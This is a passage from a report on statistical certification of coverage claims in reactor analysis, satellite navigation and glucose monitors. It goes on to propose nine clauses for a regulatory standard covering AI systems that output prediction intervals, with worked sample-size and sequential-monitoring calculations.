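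In daily operation, doubt about the position error usually leads to a loss of service. In the last quarter of 2025, approaches down to 200 feet were available 100% of the time in Atlanta but only 92.6% in Iqaluit, in northern Canada. The FAA attributes most of the notable interruptions to disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, which made WAAS widen its bounds. Pilots then had to use another procedure or airport. Such changes are costly, but less dangerous than flying an approach with too narrow a bound.

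### Glucose meters: 95% of readings within 15%

People with diabetes use glucose readings to decide how much insulin to take. If a device reads too high, they may inject too much, and their blood sugar can fall low enough to cause confusion, seizures or death. A meter measures the glucose in a drop of blood from the fingertip. A continuous monitor has a small sensor under the skin and reports a new value every few minutes.

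The current version of ISO 15197, the international standard for glucose meters, dates from 2013. It requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. It also requires 99% of readings to fall in the zones of an error chart where a mistake would have little or no effect on treatment.

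A manufacturer tests three production lots of glucose test strips on at least 100 people, with two readings per person from each lot. At least 95% of the readings from each lot must be good, which means at least 190 out of 200. The standard sets no confidence level for this result. If readings were independent, a lot with a true rate of 93% would pass 17% of the time. A lot with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass 58% of the time, but a meter with three such lots would pass only 20% of the time. Requiring all three lots to pass therefore provides some of the assurance a confidence bound would give.

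Independent tests show that approval does not ensure this accuracy in devices on sale. In 2018, David Klonoff and colleagues published tests of 18 glucose meters on the US market, counting a reading as accurate if it met the same 15 mg/dL or 15% limits. Only six met the researchers' standard in all three studies. The best meter was accurate in 100% of readings and the worst in 71%, so the worst missed the limits nearly six times as often as permitted.

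With roughly 300 readings per meter, a result of 71% can't be due to chance. Some of the meters had reached the market under an older limit of 20%, so a failure does not always mean that the manufacturer broke the rules. Shoppers could not tell these meters from the others, and a poor result did not automatically remove a meter from sale.

### Continuous monitors: a confidence bound for each range

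In the US, FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets special controls for continuous glucose monitors that can send readings directly to other devices, including automatic insulin pumps. For each glucose range, the manufacturer must calculate the share of accurate readings and the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that share. This lower bound must exceed the figure in the last column.

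| Monitor's reading | Permitted difference from blood value | Lower confidence bound must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% |

The rule also forbids the most dangerous errors. In the study, the monitor may never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70. The rule sets other limits on readings that show glucose rising quickly when it is falling, or the reverse.

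Because the requirement applies to the lower confidence bound, smaller studies need higher observed accuracy to pass. For the bound to exceed 85%, about 87% of readings below 70 mg/dL must be accurate in a study with 1,000 independent readings, and about 90% in a study with 100. Even if every reading is accurate, the manufacturer needs at least 299 independent readings to put the bound above 99%, the same number as for 99% coverage in a reactor analysis. Readings from one sensor a few minutes apart are not independent, so the manufacturer needs many more in practice.

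The table groups results by the monitor's reading, whereas ISO 15197 groups them by the laboratory value. Grouping by reading, as the US does, is more useful to a patient, who sees only the reading. Someone whose monitor shows 60 mg/dL can look up the accuracy of readings below 70. The separate ranges also prevent good results at high glucose levels from hiding poor ones at low levels, where mistakes are most dangerous.

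The rule, as reproduced by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, requires a clinical study that represents the intended users and the device's full measuring range. Accuracy must remain consistent for as long as the patient wears the sensor. A device that fails these requirements can't enter the market as an integrated monitor under this rule, so its maker has to improve it or seek approval by another route.

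A clinical study can show that the sensors it tested are accurate, but it cannot rule out later manufacturing faults. In November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings. It traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected. The company had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault.

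### What each regime proves by sampling

The three regimes sample different things, and each relies on an assumption that its sample cannot test.

| | What the evidence samples | What it takes from models or engineering | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Simulation runs | The simulator and the ranges of its inputs | Reports of errors in the analysis |
| Satellite navigation | Position errors in many conditions | The tails, and the list and frequency of faults | Comparison with known positions every second |
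| Continuous glucose monitors | Readings from people, compared with blood tests | That later sensors and users resemble those in the study | Complaints, inspections and recalls |

Glucose monitors have the most direct evidence of the three, since manufacturers compare their readings with measured blood glucose. This kind of testing is feasible because the rules tolerate frequent errors. A few hundred readings are enough to show 85% or even 99% coverage, but no affordable study could show a failure rate as low as one in ten million.

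The reactor analysis meets the mathematical conditions most exactly, because the analyst draws the inputs at random, which makes the runs independent and gives them the same distribution. Glucose readings from the same person and navigation errors from the same hour are not independent. But the reactor analyst gets independent runs by sampling a model, and there are almost no real accidents to compare the result with.

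Of the three fields, satellite navigation depends most on engineering judgement, but it also has the strongest checks during operation. Like the Basel test of banks' loss limits, it compares each error bound with the actual error. A bank's supervisor may need a year of exceptions to conclude that a model is poor, but the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) can widen a bound or withdraw the service within seconds, before a pilot relies on it.

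## What a certification standard for intervals would have to demand

The rules for reactors, satellite navigation and glucose monitors each apply to one kind of system. Most AI systems that produce intervals fall under broader rules, and as of December 2026 none of the main broader rules sets a coverage level.

### What present rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life, but it doesn't set a numerical level. Each system's instructions must declare its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. High-risk systems include many used in education, law enforcement and public services, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

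The maker must also disclose foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, according to a passage Davenport quotes in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) add in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the technical documentation must justify the metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. A maker could choose coverage as its metric, but Article 15 does not require it to.

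These duties do not apply yet because, according to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Makers that follow an approved European standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

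Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the accuracy standard must require makers to choose accuracy metrics, declare them and measure them reliably, but the request sets no minimum. Work on the standard began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. That was almost a year after the deadline, and the request expires in February 2027. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the acceptable error rate to makers, because uses vary so much and standards bodies avoid value judgements.

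BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* describes a planned international specification and notes that existing AI standards do not cover the subject in detail. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024, and it was still at the registration stage in 2026. Germany already has a voluntary specification, DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), with clauses on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence.

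The broadest US guidance on AI medical devices, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, appeared as a draft in January 2025. The FDA lists the final version on its B-list of lower-priority publications. The guidance is nonbinding and sets no general coverage level, though the FDA does set coverage levels for particular devices, as in its rule for glucose monitors.

The vehicle standards UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 also set no coverage level for predicted positions. UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles, requires the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but sets no pass mark for performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to find and reduce safety-related errors in a vehicle's AI components.

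A general standard could let the regulator for each field choose the coverage level, while setting strict requirements for the evidence needed to support a claim of reaching it. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) similarly start from the requirements of the intended use in their framework for choosing uncertainty methods.

No regulator has adopted the nine clauses that follow. Many draw on the regimes described earlier, but the combination and the worked numbers are original to this report.

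### State the claim and record the intervals first

The first clause would require the maker to state which cases the claim covers, how far ahead the intervals apply, and whether the percentage refers to each interval or to several at once. If the maker left out that last detail, a "95%" claim for a car's eight predicted positions could mean that all eight fall inside their intervals 95% of the time, or as little as 60%. To test the wording, two auditors could separately sort 200 past cases into successes, misses and cases outside the claim, and the claim would be too vague to certify if they disagreed.

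A maker could abuse this clause by leaving out every difficult case. An oximeter certified only for people with light skin might have excellent coverage and still be used on everyone. The maker should therefore publish the share of real use that falls outside the claim, and the product should warn users when a case falls outside it.

The second clause would require the maker to deposit every interval with an outside body before the outcome is known. Otherwise the maker could adjust the widths afterward or drop bad forecasts. The outside body would compare the number of intervals with the number of cases handled and count a missing interval as a miss, as the Basel test does.

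Testing intervals against new outcomes is slow if those outcomes take years to arrive. For a system that reads scans, a sealed archive of old cases can replace the wait, provided the maker has never seen it and uses it only once. An archive is less suitable for testing a language model's forecasts, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training.

### Require a lower bound on coverage

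Under the third clause, the maker would have to show that the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true coverage reaches the required level. If 190 of 200 intervals contain the outcome, the measured coverage is 95%, but that would not be enough because the lower end is only 91.7%. For independent cases, the test is an exact binomial calculation, which becomes the 59-run rule used for reactors when no misses are permitted.

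If patients give several readings each, the tester can pick one per patient at random or correct for the correlation between readings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a related problem with skin images, where pictures of the same patient can end up in both the training and the test data. Splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of how the system will perform on new people.

The main objection is that many sound products would fail, as in the reactor test. The regulator can fail fewer of them by allowing some misses in a larger test or by certifying a lower minimum. Both choices matter more when the test covers several groups.

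### A worked example with ten patient groups

The fourth clause would set a minimum coverage for groups and conditions named in advance. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its device's intervals have 95% coverage in each of ten patient groups. The regulator certifies each group separately and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying even one.

With 59 patients per group and no misses, a group with slightly less than 95% coverage passes almost 5% of the time. If all ten groups were that bad, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be about 39%. An even split of the permitted error gives each group 5%/10 = 0.5%. With no misses allowed, the number of patients n must then satisfy

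0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.005, so n ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.95 = 103.3.

Each group needs 104 patients, or 1,040 in all. By Boole's inequality, the total chance of a wrong certificate is at most 5%, even if results in different groups are related.

If the test allows k misses, n must be large enough that a group with 95% coverage has k or fewer misses at most 0.5% of the time. The last two columns show how a device with 99% true coverage in every group would do, assuming independent results.

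| Misses allowed per group | Patients per group | Patients in all | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 1,040 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 146 | 1,460 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 182 | 1,820 | 73% | 4% |
| 3 | 216 | 2,160 | 83% | 15% |
| 5 | 279 | 2,790 | 94% | 52% |
| 10 | 423 | 4,230 | 99.6% | 96% |

The smallest test is nearly useless to a maker that wants all ten certificates. Even a device that missed only a fifth as often as claimed would pass all ten tests in just three attempts out of 100,000. A test that such a device is likely to pass needs about four times as many patients.

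The burden would be smaller if the regulator issued a single certificate, and only when all ten groups passed. The regulator could then test each group at the full 5% level, because a device with a deficient group could be certified only if that group passed, and the chance of that would be at most 5%. Zero misses in 59 patients per group would be enough to pass.

Separate certificates can also require fewer patients if the regulator uses a method that Sture Holm published in 1979. The regulator tests the group with the strongest evidence at the 0.5% significance level, the next at 5%/9, and so on up to 5% for the last, stopping at the first failure. With no misses allowed, the required group size ranges from 104 for the first group to 59 for the last, and the total is 883 instead of 1,040. The group whose patients are hardest to find can be the smallest.

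Lowering the minimum coverage helps more. If the regulator accepts 90% in each group, then at the same 0.5% error, a group of 200 patients may have up to nine misses, and a device with 98% coverage in every group passes all ten tests 93% of the time. But patients in a certified group could then face almost twice the claimed miss rate.

### Which groups to name

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that test data can represent women and Black patients correctly as separate groups but still contain too few Black women to reveal a problem. Naming every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations. If the 5% error is split evenly among them and no misses are allowed, each combination requires only 194 patients instead of 104, but the total rises to almost 200,000.

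The standard can't demand exact coverage for every individual, since no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. It can name groups for which earlier evidence suggests problems, such as patients with dark skin for oximeters or turning vehicles for trajectory forecasts. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* refers to work by Michael Kläs and colleagues on "uncertainty wrappers", which add situation-specific uncertainty estimates to an existing model. The situations a wrapper distinguishes would be natural conditions to test.

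Allen and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require a list of groups. Ideally, the ends of an interval would be the correct quantiles across all cases given that interval, but this is hard to test because identical intervals are rare. Their weaker version pools information across cases by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, and it estimates how much of the interval score comes from miscalibration. It can detect intervals that are too narrow whenever the forecaster is most confident, but not miscalibration in a group whose intervals look the same as everyone else's, so the named groups are still necessary.

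### Limit the width

Makers could pass every test so far by issuing very wide intervals. Davenport describes a similar problem with accuracy. If 1% of people have a certain cancer, a test that always returns "no cancer" is wrong 1% of the time. A second test that finds every cancer but also flags 2% of healthy people is wrong 1.98% of the time, so the first test is more accurate despite being useless.

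The fifth clause would therefore limit the average interval score and the share of intervals too wide to guide the decision. The tester could require a better score than that of a simple reference method, such as a constant-width interval based on past errors, on the same cases. If a maker widens correct normal intervals by 31%, coverage rises from 95% to 99%, but the average score gets 13% worse.

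A maker might need that same extra width to pass the ten-group test, so a strict limit on the score could reject the intervals that the coverage rule encourages. When a group passes with no misses in 104 cases, the result is evidence of overcoverage, since exactly 95% coverage would produce it only 0.5% of the time. Larger tests reduce the conflict because makers can pass them with coverage closer to the claimed level. Where larger tests are too expensive, the regulator has to decide how much excess width to accept for the extra assurance.

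An interval for a rare tissue type may have to be wide to achieve its claimed coverage, and a strict limit on width could tempt the maker to narrow it. The standard should let the system decline such cases, as the prostate AI does, if the maker reports how often it declines in each group.

### Limit the size and clustering of misses

Coverage can be correct even when a few misses are ruinous or the misses all fall in the same week. The sixth clause would require the maker to declare a maximum average excess beyond the interval and a maximum number of misses in a short run of cases. If outcomes are independent and coverage is 95%, the probability of five or more misses in 20 consecutive cases is only 0.3%. A long record will still contain some run of 20 with at least five misses by chance, so the tester must account for the length of the whole record when setting the limit, for example by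 simulation.

Small tests contain little information about the size of misses. A 95% interval tested on 200 cases produces about ten misses, and if their excesses follow an exponential distribution, the average excess has a standard error of 32%. Rejecting a product for a modest overrun on such evidence would be unfair. But a single miss far beyond anything the maker said was possible should at least prompt an investigation.

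### Keep checking after release

Conditions can change after the certification test, so the seventh clause would require the maker to keep comparing intervals with outcomes. Repeating an ordinary 5% test will raise too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it grows with further checks.

A sequential test avoids this. The simple one below uses the likelihood ratio, which Abraham Wald made the basis of sequential testing in the 1940s. It compares a miss rate of 10% with the claimed 5%:

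- Start with a stake of 1.
- After each miss, multiply the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2.
- After each success, multiply it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947.
- Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the true miss rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the rate is lower, the stake tends to shrink. In either case, as in e-backtesting, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. This bound holds even if successive cases depend on one another, as long as the chance of a miss never exceeds 5% given everything already observed.

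If actual coverage is 80%, the alarm comes after about 35 cases on average. At 90% it takes about 160, and at 92% nearly 600. At 93% the stake tends to shrink, so the alarm may never come. To detect small shortfalls, the monitor can divide the initial stake among several versions of the test, including some that compare a 5% miss rate with one such as 7%.

This version reacts slowly if coverage falls late. After 500 cases with exactly 25 misses, the stake is about 0.0002 and must grow about 85,000-fold to set off the alarm. E. S. Page's 1954 method avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer limited to 5%. But with an alarm level of 1,000, an accurate system goes at least 1,000 cases between false alarms on average, and a drop to 80% coverage sets off the alarm after about 75 cases.

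Monitoring is hardest for devices such as oximeters, because only a special study reveals their errors. Routine blood samples are a poor substitute for such a study because hospitals take them mostly from very sick patients.

### Match the response to the evidence

The eighth clause would set the consequences in advance, in steps like the Basel zones. With Page's version of the stake, the maker might have to notify users when the stake reaches 100, widen the intervals at 1,000 and suspend the product at 10,000. If coverage drops to 80%, the stake reaches these levels after about 50, 75 and 100 cases on average.

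Regulators who prefer a fixed review period can use the Basel Committee's rule for samples of other sizes. The amber zone begins at the smallest number of misses for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 100 outcomes of a 95% interval, amber would run from 9 to 14 misses and red would begin at 15.

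Automatic penalties can take effect at the worst time, as bank regulators argued in March 2020. Withdrawing a medical device may be more dangerous than using it with wider intervals. Regulators therefore need the power to waive a penalty, but not the power to erase misses, as US bank regulators did in 2020. Penalties also give makers a reason to hide misses, so someone else should collect the outcomes.

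### Test again when the model changes

The ninth clause would end a certificate when the maker changes the model in a way that could alter its errors, because a new version can have better average accuracy but worse coverage in one group. The maker would then have to repeat the coverage test on cases not used in the update.

Frequent updates weaken the protection certification gives and increase the number of test cases it needs. If a maker released 12 deficient versions in a year and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each deficient version's chance of passing would have to be at most 5%/12. A test that allows no misses would then need 107 fresh cases per version instead of 59.

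The FDA already lets makers of AI devices get approval in advance for specified changes, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Updates covered by the plan then need no new application, though other changes still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An interval standard could use the same mechanism. The plan would set the coverage test, the groups it applies to and its error limit. The maker could then release an urgent repair with temporarily wider intervals while new cases come in.

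### When there are too few outcomes

Rare conditions are the most serious obstacle. A group that makes up 1% of patients is manageable, because a study can recruit 104 of them directly instead of waiting for them to turn up among 10,400 patients. Forecasters can't produce extra financial crises or extreme winters to test against. If a crisis comes once a decade and counts as one independent trial, a test that needs 59 trials takes 590 years.

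Pooling records adds few independent trials, because one crisis hits many banks or regions at once, and simulations have the same limits here as in reactor analysis. For these conditions, the certificate should state that coverage is unproven. It should also list the threats the maker considered and the engineering evidence for each, as is done in satellite navigation.
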